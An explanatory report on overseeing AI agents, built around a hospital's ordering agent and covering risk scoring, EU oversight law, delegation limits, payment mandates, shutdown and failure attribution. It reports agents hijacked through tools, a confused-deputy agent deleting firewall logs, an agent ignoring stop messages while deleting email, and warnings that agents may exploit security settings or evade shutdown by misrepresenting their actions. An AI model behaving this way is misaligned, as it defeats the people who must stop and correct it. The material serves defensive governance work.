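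When people can't review an agent's decisions, that can justify giving the agent more autonomy or less, depending on the risk. A hospital whose staff have no time to check paper towel orders can automate them because little can go wrong, but it has reason to keep the agent from ordering a substitute medicine that nobody can check in time.

Another company's agent can also move an order into a higher tier. Suppose a pharmacist approves the usual medicine, and the sales agent replies that it is out of stock and that an equivalent will arrive tomorrow. If the ordering agent accepts, it buys a substitute that the pharmacist did not approve. The hospital therefore needs to classify the reply as well as the order, and the agent should stop whenever the product, strength or quantity changes.

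### Reducing risk to a single score

A table like this one works for three kinds of order, but a hospital buys thousands of products. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose software that scores each action an agent is about to take. A language model, with a person's help where needed, rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and reversibility. AURA then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100:

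**score = 100 × (sum of weight × rating) / (sum of weights)**

If a dimension matters in several contexts, its rating is itself a weighted average. In the sample settings, software approves actions that score below 30 and adds precautions to those between 30 and 60, while actions that score 60 or more go to a person. In the paper's example, signing the user up on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user before it submits the form.

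An average can hide one severe risk. Suppose the substitute medicine rates 0.9 for harm to patients and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions: privacy, fairness, cost and security. With equal weights, the score is

**100 × (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 5 = 26**

and the software approves the order. Harm to patients would have to count nearly seven times as much as each of the others before the score reached 60.

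Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem and also measure how unevenly the risk is spread. When the average is low but the variance is high, they recommend reviewing the dimensions that stand out. A hospital that looked only at the score would miss the high variance. It would be simpler to send a pharmacist every order rated high for harm to patients, whatever the average, and AURA allows such fixed rules to override the score.

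The ratings may be wrong. The paper cites the concern that in a fully automated evaluation, a language model ends up assessing its own assessments. It also doesn't compare AURA's scores with later harm, so a score of 26 has no established relationship to the chance of an accident. Scores like these can help staff sort a long list, but the hospital would still need to check the cut-offs against its own errors.

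### The EU's duty of human oversight

The agencies' guidance and IMDA's framework are voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

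Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop may be enough for some uses. The only fixed rule on approval is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

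Agent-only operation in a high-risk use is hard to reconcile with Article 14 because nobody is there to intervene. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems must also assign competent people to oversee them, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Act's Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that some systems should have built-in limits that they cannot override. These limits do not replace human oversight.

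The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III of the EU AI Act, a list of sensitive uses. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't either, because the draft guidelines assess agentic systems as a whole, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Act has exemptions for some uses on the list, but another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that a system loses them if it is part of a larger system whose joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

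The hospital's ordering agent is probably not high-risk under these rules. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and essential services, but doesn't list purchasing supplies. The agent could become high-risk if it chose treatments for particular patients, since software for that purpose may count as a medical device. It could also become high-risk because of how its developer describes it. Under the draft guidelines, a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless its documents consistently exclude high-risk uses, which the law firm Hogan Lovells calls a "very significant expansion" of the rules. An agent that sorts job applications is high-risk, but one that orders the wrong heart medicine may not be, so the hospital can't rely on the legal category to identify dangerous orders.

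Article 14 does not yet apply, because the high-risk rules have been postponed. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

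One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the hospital lets its agent place any order of up to 50 euros for towels or similar supplies. Each order is low-risk, but a thousand of them expose the hospital to a loss of 50,000 euros, as much as one error in an order for refrigerated medicine.

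How serious this is depends on whether the errors have a common cause. If each order has a separate 0.5% chance of being wrong and a wrong order loses its full value, the hospital can expect five errors and a loss of 250 euros. The chance of losing more than 750 euros is below one in 10,000. If there is instead a 0.5% chance that a single fault, such as a misread delivery address, spoils all thousand orders, the expected loss is still 250 euros. But the hospital would lose 50,000 euros one time in 200 and nothing otherwise. Neither a limit on each order nor the expected loss distinguishes between these cases.

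A limit on the total does more to contain a common fault. If the agent can spend 1,000 euros a day, the most it can waste is

**daily limit × days until someone notices**

With an audit every two weeks, as at Dayos, that could be 14,000 euros. If someone checks the day's total every evening, the amount falls to 1,000 euros. A total limit also restricts an agent that gets around the 50-euro limit by splitting a large order. It could still place ten 50-euro orders in a day, but not a hundred. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's framework, sets this kind of limit on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the whole bank transfer at the total base salary plus a margin.

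Sample audits are also better at finding common faults than rare ones. If five of 1,000 orders are wrong and an auditor reads 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 23%. If a fault has spoiled a fifth of the orders, the auditor will almost certainly find it. Audits done often enough are therefore well suited to catching faults that add up to a large loss.

Other harms can add up without reaching any spending limit. One order reveals little about the hospital, but a thousand might show the distributor which wards are full and which medicines are running low. The distributor's sales agent could use this information to decide when to raise prices. The hospital would have to limit what its agent discloses as well as what it spends.

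### Low-risk work that feeds high-risk decisions

An agent that only counts boxes in the stockroom can cause harm even though it can't buy anything. IMDA warns that an invented inventory figure can lead later steps to order far too much or too little. If another agent uses the count to decide how much medicine to order, an error in the count can matter as much as an error in the order.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario involving an attack. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to be acting. A review of the tool alone would have found little risk.

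One remedy is to give each agent the tier of the most dangerous decision that uses its output. The agent that counts stock would then need the same supervision as medicine orders. But if the hospital applied this rule consistently, nearly every agent would be in the top tier, since most information in a hospital eventually affects a patient. The tiers would no longer help the hospital decide where to use a pharmacist's time.

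A more practical approach is to check information when it passes from a lower tier to a higher one. The hospital could accept the automated count for towels but have someone count the vials before a medicine order. IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data can move through the system, which would show where these checks belong. But the hospital can trace data only through its own systems. The distributor may treat its sales agent's delivery estimates as low-risk without knowing that the hospital uses them to schedule operations. The hospital would have to tell the distributor how it uses the estimates, or confirm an estimate with a person before scheduling an operation around it.

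### Who decides what counts as low-risk

The organisation that sorts the tasks usually gains from automating them. Dayos scored its own tickets, saved on licences and sells the platform that its agent runs on. Under the EU's rules, too, the company that provides a system makes the first decision on whether its intended purpose is high-risk, based largely on how the company's own documents describe that purpose.

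The European Commission partly addresses this problem. National market surveillance authorities supervise the companies' assessments, and a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. This should discourage the most obvious evasion, but the Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft and the authorities cannot examine every product.

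Self-assessment is also least reliable where outsiders face the greatest danger. If Dayos's agent mishandles a password reset, Dayos suffers most of the harm, so it has a good reason to score its tickets carefully. If the hospital's agent orders the wrong medicine, the patient suffers most, while the purchasing office keeps the savings. The hospital could have its pharmacists and patient-safety staff assign the tiers and write down their reasons before anyone calculates the savings.

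### What strict limits cost

Limits on autonomy can also cause harm. Suppose a hospital ward runs low on a medicine at 3 a.m. and the usual product is out of stock. The agent could order a substitute in seconds, but under the rules it must wait for a pharmacist who arrives at 8 a.m. If another hospital takes the last of the substitute in the meantime, a patient may go without treatment.

The standard advice on safe failure doesn't fit hospitals well, because a refused order there can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, and IMDA suggests refusing an action if the human supervisor can't be reached. Stopping is usually safe for an IT ticket, but the risk assessment for a hospital agent should include the harm from waiting.

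Raposo (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this. If the demands are excessive, companies may give up useful systems along with dangerous ones. The delay at least gives legislators another year to find out which duties are worth the burden.

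The hospital can reduce the drawbacks of its limits without letting the agent buy medicines alone. At three in the morning, the agent could find every available substitute, ask the distributor to hold them for an hour and call the pharmacist on duty, who would then need only a few minutes to decide. Reserving stock is easy to undo, so it can be in a lower tier than buying, as long as the agent can't reserve everything the distributor has.

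### Evidence for more autonomy

The agencies recommend expanding an agent's autonomy as evaluations justify it, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. As a rough guide, if an agent makes no errors in *n* independently checked orders, its true error rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence.

Suppose again that the agent saves the hospital 5 euros of staff time per order. For paper towels, where an error costs 20 euros, the agent is worth using if it gets fewer than one order in four wrong, and about a dozen correct orders in a row are enough to show that. For medicines, where an error costs 50,000 euros, the error rate has to be below one in 10,000, and the hospital would need 30,000 correct orders in a row to show that. This would take three years at 10,000 orders a year, and an agent with the 0.5% error rate used earlier would make about 150 errors in that time.

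Someone who checks the orders properly also has to find them correct. Approvals are weaker evidence of correctness. In the website example, Satta Chiris and Mishra would let the agent complete future low-risk sign-ups on its own if the user has consistently approved them. But a long record of approvals may show only that the user stopped reading because of approval fatigue. The hospital could get better evidence from a trial in which pharmacists write their own orders first and then compare them with the agent's unsent ones. The trial itself would save no time, but it wouldn't expose patients to the agent's errors.

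The hospital would also have to repeat the trial whenever the developer replaces the model or the distributor changes its sales agent. Simulating thousands of orders overnight can make retesting cheaper, but a simulation contains only the problems that someone thought to include.

Dayos is prepared to reconsider some of its closed tasks once safeguards such as verification by several agents and real-time detection of unusual behaviour have been shown to work in real use. The hospital would need to show that the safeguards catch planted errors, including errors that several agents are likely to share. It should also decide in advance what would reverse the change. For example, one medicine of the wrong strength could be enough to return every medicine order to a pharmacist.

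When errors are rare but severe, the hospital may never collect enough evidence of the agent's accuracy. It could still justify more autonomy by making the task less dangerous. If the distributor agreed to hold each glove order for a day and to replace wrong deliveries within hours, most errors would do little harm, and the agent could order gloves alone after a much shorter trial. The same agreement would reduce the risk less for a substitute medicine, because a nurse could give a patient the wrong one before anyone noticed the mistake.

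## Permissions, limits and shutdown in chains of agents

The hospital has to enforce its limits on what its ordering agent may buy, even when the agent passes work to other agents. Writing the limits into the agent's instructions gives weak protection, because the model may misread them or an outsider's message may override them. IMDA prefers access controls that make a forbidden action impossible. For example, a payment service could reject a forbidden order whatever the agent had concluded. To do that, the service has to know which agent placed the order, who it acts for and how much authority it has left.

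### An identity and an owner for each agent

Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, linked to a named person who oversees its setup and behavior. If the hospital runs three copies of the ordering agent and one malfunctions, it can then stop that copy alone. Lending the agent an employee's login is the easiest way to give it access, but the hospital's records would then show the agent's orders as the buyer's, and nobody could block the agent without also locking out the buyer.

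The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys. The agent signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The deployer keeps a registry of approved agents, refuses any key that isn't in it, and regularly compares the registry with the agents actually running.

IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so the hospital would have to follow the links from agent to agent until it reached a person. IMDA also recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts. If one ordering agent serves both the pharmacy and the cleaning staff, each order should show which one it was for.

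A valid signature proves only that the sender holds the key, which a thief may have copied.

### Passing on part of a mandate

Suppose the purchasing manager gives the ordering agent a *mandate*, a signed record of what it may do. The mandate allows the agent to spend 5,000 euros on ward supplies this week. The agent starts a second agent to buy gloves and gives it permission to spend 500 of the 5,000 euros.

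| | Ordering agent | Glove agent |
|---|---|---|
| Authority comes from | Purchasing manager | Ordering agent |
| Spending limit | 5,000 euros | 500 euros |
| Goods | Ward supplies | Gloves |
| Sellers | Two approved distributors | One of the two |
| Expires | Friday, 6 p.m. | Today, 5 p.m. |
| May pass authority on | Yes, within what is left | No |

Permissions cannot widen from left to right. The same rule applies to the manager, because IMDA advises people not to give an agent wider permissions than their own.

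The glove agent now finds a bulk offer for 620 euros and tries to accept it. The payment service refuses, although most of the 5,000 euros is unspent. The glove agent can buy fewer gloves or ask the ordering agent for a larger share, but it can't raise its own limit.

A smaller request can fail too, because a payment of *r* euros has to fit within what is left at both levels:

**r ≤ min(5,000 − S₁, 500 − S₂)**

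Here S₁ is everything spent under the manager's mandate and S₂ is what the glove agent has spent. If other purchases have already used 4,700 euros, a 400-euro glove order fails even though the glove agent has spent nothing.

The service itself has to enforce the overall spending limit. Otherwise the ordering agent could grant each of twelve agents a 500-euro share, and together they could spend 6,000 euros without any of them exceeding its share. The hospital could instead set money aside whenever the ordering agent grants a share, so that the eleventh grant fails. That is safer, but it ties up money that some agents will never use.

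IMDA says authority should generally be non-transferable. This arrangement is compatible with that if the glove agent gets a new, smaller grant under its own key and never receives a copy of the ordering agent's key. The manager can then cancel the glove agent's 500 euros without affecting anything else. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would allow an agent to delegate only with an expiry timer and a record of the whole chain of grants. IMDA acknowledges that current systems have trouble with agents that start further agents.

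Authority can also change after it is granted but before it is used. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent whose permissions the company checked only at start-up. An attacker took over a scheduling component from another supplier, and the agent kept relying on its stored approvals, which gave the attacker access to customers' accounts. The agencies therefore want a fresh proof of identity before every sensitive action and a central service that decides whether to allow each request.

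Such a service can also stop everything if it fails, including urgent orders. A short expiry time is a reasonable compromise. If the distributor accepts a mandate for 15 minutes after each check, orders continue through a brief outage. If the manager cancels an agent's mandate at 10:00, the agent can keep ordering until 10:15 at the latest.

### The confused deputy

An agent with wide permissions may act on a request from someone who lacks them, a problem security engineers call the *confused deputy*. In one of the agencies' examples, an update agent can change any file on a company's devices. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. It is genuine and its permissions allow the deletion, but nothing checks whether the person asking was entitled to request it.

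The glove agent could get its 620-euro order through in the same way, by asking the pharmacy's agent, which has a 20,000-euro limit, to place it. If the pharmacy agent treats the message as an instruction, the hospital pays, and the record shows an ordinary purchase by an authorised agent. Neither agent has to be malicious. Reid and colleagues note that the problem can also arise without AI agents, but that language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it.

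The remedy is to judge the request by the authority of whoever first made it. The pharmacy agent would forward the glove agent's grant with the order. The payment service would then apply the smaller of the two limits, 500 euros, and refuse the payment.

Applied everywhere, this rule would block useful work. A ward's agent may have no permission to buy medicines, but it should still ask the pharmacy for them. The pharmacy agent therefore needs a list of the requests it may accept from agents with less authority, such as a repeat of the ward's usual order. Each entry is a deliberate exception to the rule, and one that is too broad brings back the confused deputy problem.

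### Payments with no person present

Card payments usually assume that the buyer is present at checkout. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, points out that a person may now consent long before an agent pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google has donated to the FIDO Alliance, records that earlier consent. Version 0.2, which added payments with no human present, came out on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

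The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, divides such a purchase into these steps:

1. The agent drafts two *open mandates*. One sets conditions on what it may buy, and the other on how it may pay.
2. The person reads and signs them on a screen that runs ordinary code, with no language model involved. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
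3. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller signs a description of the order and its price.
4. The agent signs two *closed mandates* for exactly that order and sends them with the relevant parts of the open ones.
5. The seller checks the order against the person's conditions, and the companies handling the payment check the payment. They return signed receipts that accept or reject it.

The closed mandates include a digital fingerprint of the seller's description, so the agent can't get approval for gloves and then pay for something else. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code has to carry out the checks. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the person approved and what each company saw. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is a standard form for such evidence that lets a card issuer check it without relying on the seller's logs.

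This is much better evidence than a line in the seller's records, but the checks cover only the written conditions. If the hospital's mandate allows 40 vials of a vaccine for up to 2,000 euros and doesn't specify a temperature, a delivery of frozen vials would still pass the checks.

An agent might also use the same mandate to pay for two orders. AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but a faulty or hijacked agent could ignore that rule. If two sellers receive the same 500-euro mandate, neither can see the other's order. The company that supplies the payment credentials can more easily notice the reuse, provided both payments go through it.

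For a chain of agents, the largest gap in AP2 is delegation. The specification mentions that one shopping agent could pass a mandate to another, but the current version does not cover this. AP2 therefore has no standard way to express the glove agent's 500-euro share. The truck is also a separate purchase, so the distributor's agent would need a mandate from the distributor.

### Unfinished standards

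The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the US standards agency NIST, opened its work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper raises basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue and revoke its keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference abstract that also mentions a planned demonstration project.

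The centre has since published a summary of the comments and takes further feedback on a rolling basis. On 27 October NIST published a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The centre has yet to draft a description of the project, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which these agencies now write instead of "AI".) The hospital therefore can't yet buy an agent that meets a finished US standard from this project.

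Payment standards are further along, but there are several. Two FIDO working groups are continuing work on AP2. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the companies in a card payment see what the consumer authorised. Meta and the software company Sierra are leading a "Personal Agent Protocol" in an already crowded field, according to クラウド Watch's *乱立するエージェント標準の本命になれるか MetaとSierraが主導する「Personal Agent Protocol」* (2026). If the hospital and the distributor choose incompatible protocols, the sales agent may be unable to read the hospital's mandate.

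The hospital can still manage its own agents. Reid and colleagues consider the technology mature for linking agents to accountable people inside one organisation. The main thing missing is agreement between organisations.

### Caps and automatic pauses

A spending cap limits the total loss, while a cap on the rate of orders gives someone time to notice a fault. Suppose 20 agents share the 5,000-euro mandate, and each places six 50-euro orders an hour. A fault that affects all of them could use up the money in 50 minutes. If the hospital allows only 12 such orders an hour across all the agents, the same fault would need more than eight hours to use it up.

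The total number of agents needs its own cap. If every agent may start three others, one agent can lead to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 more within five generations without any agent exceeding its limit. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide caps on how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other software and how much computing they use.

Software can also pause the agents when their behaviour looks abnormal, for example when orders reach three times the usual hourly number. A flu outbreak could push orders that high, so someone has to be available to check the orders and restart the agents.

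NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, recommends ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. It also advises organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. On that assumption, the hospital should keep its caps and pauses in software that the agents can't change.

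### Agents that outlive their supervisor

Suppose the ordering agent starts five sub-agents to compare prices, and a technician stops it for behaving oddly. The sub-agents are separate programs, so they may keep running and even place orders. The next morning, a new ordering agent detects an empty shelf and orders the same goods again. Reid and colleagues call sub-agents left running like this "orphaned instances" and regard them as a sign that the organisation isn't keeping track of its agents.

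They recommend *recursive shutdown*, in which a supervising agent that is shut down tells its sub-agents to shut down too. But a supervisor that has crashed can't send the message, so they also recommend limiting how long every agent can run. The hospital could let each sub-agent run for five minutes at a time and have the platform renew the permission only while the supervisor is working. If the supervisor crashed, its sub-agents would then run for five more minutes at most.

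To shut the agents down, the hospital should first prevent all of them from starting new ones. Otherwise, a new sub-agent could appear just after the shutdown message goes out. The hospital can then revoke the agents' keys, so that the payment service refuses the agents' requests even if they are still running, and end the programs. Finally, it should compare what is still running with the registry.

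Asking an agent to stop is much less reliable than ending its program, as the Meta director found when her OpenClaw agent ignored her messages and kept deleting her email. The six agencies also warn that an agent may try to avoid shutdown by misrepresenting what it is doing.

Stopping an agent suddenly can itself cause harm. If the distributor shuts down its sales agent after the agent has accepted a vaccine order but before it has booked the truck, the vaccine may sit on the loading dock. Someone has to go through the unfinished tasks and complete or cancel each one.

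### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets tested caps and pauses on fast, interacting software long before companies used AI agents. The best-documented case is the US market crash of 6 May 2010, which staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. To limit its speed, the investor's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' algorithms bought contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the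 market's volume, so the investor's algorithm sold faster.

A limit defined as a share of activity loosens when activity surges, which is when it is most needed. The hospital would have this problem if it capped its ordering agent at a percentage of all the messages the three companies' agents exchange. A fixed limit on orders per hour would not rise with the number of messages.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The regulators found that selling pressure eased and buyers' interest grew in that time. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, though one episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

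The pause didn't cover individual shares, which kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had paused separately in response to the falling prices, which left few buyers for the orders still arriving. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges and regulators later agreed to cancel these trades.

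Pauses that firms set separately can make things worse, even if each is sensible for the firm that uses it. If every distributor's sales agent stopped whenever orders surged, hospitals in an outbreak would have nobody to buy from. A pause works best when it covers everyone who depends on the same market, which requires an operator with power over all of them.

### Knight Capital's missing limit

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the company describes software that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, much as the ordering agent splits its mandate.

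A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and incoming orders on that server activated an old program that Knight had not used for years. Knight had earlier moved the function that counted completed shares, so the old program kept sending child orders after the parent order was full. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had a $2 million ceiling on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them, together more than 3,000 times the ceiling. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven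 servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

Since 2011, the SEC's *market access rule* has required brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset limit or appears to be a mistake. The broker must control these checks directly. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

The rule didn't prevent the loss, because Knight had not properly built the controls it required. But it puts the check in the right place, at the last point before an order leaves the company, where it applies to orders from any program. The hospital's payment service should work the same way and keep its own count of what the agents have spent. The hospital should also test it occasionally with an order that is too large.

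The precedent has limits. An exchange can stop all trading in a contract at once, and it could undo many of the worst trades of 2010. The hospital, the distributor and the freight company do not deal with each other through an exchange, and some of their actions, such as giving a patient medicine, cannot be undone.

### Where an owner's control ends

Suppose the hospital discovers that its ordering agent has been buying the wrong vaccine. It shuts down the agent and every sub-agent, and revokes their keys. But the distributor's sales agent already has the order, and the freight company's booking agent has reserved the truck. The hospital can't stop either of them. It has to ask the distributor to cancel, and the distributor has to ask the freight company, which has no contract with the hospital. Revoking the keys prevents further orders only if the distributor checks for revoked keys.

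Under federated governance, the companies could prepare for this by agreeing on a cancellation message that every agent must pass along, a deadline for acting on it and a phone number that someone always answers. The message would need a signature, because an impostor could otherwise cancel the hospital's medicines. If the companies trade through a marketplace, its operator can suspend an agent's account. This is the closest equivalent to the exchange's pause, but the agent's program would still be running on its owner's computers.

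In an open environment, the hospital may not know whom to ask. An unfamiliar agent that floods it with fake offers may have no verifiable identity, and its owner may have forgotten about it. The hospital can block the agent, but it may return under another account. Blocking all unknown agents would also exclude legitimate ones. Pattison and colleagues report that platforms currently draw few distinctions between malicious bots and agents acting with a user's express authority.

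In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, Pattison and colleagues see a legal standard forming under which an agent needs the platform's permission as well as the user's. Such a standard would help a platform keep an agent out, but it wouldn't give anyone the means to turn the agent off.

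## Finding out which agent caused a failure

A freezer truck delivers 40 ruined vials of vaccine to a hospital. Once the hospital has stopped its agents, it wants to know what went wrong and who should pay. *Causal attribution* identifies which agent, and which of its steps, caused the outcome. *Principal attribution* identifies the person or organisation that agent was acting for.

The hospital can trace a failure to an agent without being able to identify who runs it, and the reverse. It knows which companies run the sales agent and the booking agent, but it may be unable to tell whose message led to the freezer truck. In another case, it might trace a wrong delivery address to a single email but not know whom to contact, because the agent that sent it has no verifiable identity.

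Companies may be unable to trace a failure to one agent for three reasons. They may be missing part of the record, which is the only one of these problems that better logs solve. They may have the whole record and still be unable to tell which step caused the failure. Or no single step may have caused it, because it came from several agents' choices combined.

### What to record at each handoff

The hospital's log contains its request for refrigerated vials and the sales agent's confirmation, but not the sales agent's message to the booking agent. The purchasing office therefore can't tell whether the sales agent left out the temperature or the booking agent ignored it.

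Logs can be incomplete even when one organisation runs every agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 failures from Who&When, an older research collection whose logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. In at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably work out the cause. The researchers then collected 220 failed runs with complete logs. They placed a small program between the agents and their models to copy every request and reply, so the logs did not depend on the agents' own accounts.

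Most fields in this table come from their logs. The hospital also needs the shared order number and the mandate because several companies are involved.

| What to record | What it establishes | In the vaccine order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared order number, step number and time | Which entries belong together, and in what order | All three companies can find their part of the purchase |
| Agent, model version, instructions and tools | Which agent acted, and how its deployer had set it up | The booking agent's instructions were written for frozen food |
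| Everything the agent had in front of it | Whether it had the information it needed | The booking agent never received a temperature |
| What the agent wrote | What it passed on | "Keep the goods cold" |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What it actually did | It reserved a freezer truck |
| The mandate it acted under | Who had authorised the action | The distributor had authorised the transport |

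The agents' inputs matter more for finding the faulty step than for identifying the agent that caused the failure. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an AI agent that searched the complete logs found the faulty step in 30% of runs, compared with 19% without the inputs. It named the right agent in 66% of runs with the complete logs and 56% without the inputs.

Recording inputs takes a lot of space. If an agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, a full log of a 100-step task contains 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 copies of messages. The hospital can avoid this by storing each message once and listing which messages the agent read at each step.

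Privacy is harder to protect because the agents' inputs may include patients' names and the budgets and price limits that the companies keep from each other. Neither company will want to hand all this over after every late delivery. Each could keep its own full log and send the other a digital fingerprint of every entry at the time of the handoff. An outside auditor would then read only the entries for a disputed order and check them against the fingerprints. This would reveal whether a company had rewritten an entry after seeing how the delivery went, but not whether the entry was false from the start.

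The companies also have to agree on how long to keep the log entries. If nobody notices that the vaccine froze, the hospital may not discover the problem until months later, when vaccinated patients fall ill. Deleting the logs after 30 days would protect privacy but leave investigators without records.

### How well software finds the faulty step

Even with a complete log, someone has to work out which of perhaps hundreds of steps caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this work. They built a dataset, Who&When, from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, people marked the *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The best method they tested identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

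*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results since then. Its software works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. It looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, follows their effects through the run, and uses a language model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct ranking of films, but another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing it with a second ranking, so the final answer gave five shared films instead of six. The software identified the comparison as the decisive error, as the human annotators had.

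| Failures tested | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best method of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | A 2026 model reads the whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' complete logs | An AI agent searches the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

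The high scores in the last row should be read with some caution because they come from runs with planted errors, which seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), the creators of Who&When Pro made its 12,326 failed runs by planting one error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) tested another method on two sets of runs by the same kind of multi-agent system. The method found the step that caused the failure in 80.9% of runs with planted errors and in 31.0% of runs that had failed naturally.

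The length of the runs may explain part of this gap. Accuracy on the planted errors was 78.8% in runs of four to seven agent steps and 56.1% in longer runs. Guo and colleagues also found that the records of 636 of the 811 runs revealed which step contained the planted error. They removed this clue before testing, but scores from other studies could be too high if the researchers left it in. The results on natural failures are the better guide for a real purchase.

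Giving a model the whole log identified the exact step in only 17.9% of runs, but its answer was within three steps of the right one in 68.5%, nearly matching the 71.7% for Deng and colleagues' software. That may be enough for a developer who can read the surrounding steps. But in the hospital's purchase, the hospital's agent and the freight company's can act within three steps of each other, so an answer that close could still identify the wrong agent.

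Guo and colleagues' method is also designed to distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. At each important handoff, it checks whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully. In one run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Adding these checks to a map of the dependencies between steps raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

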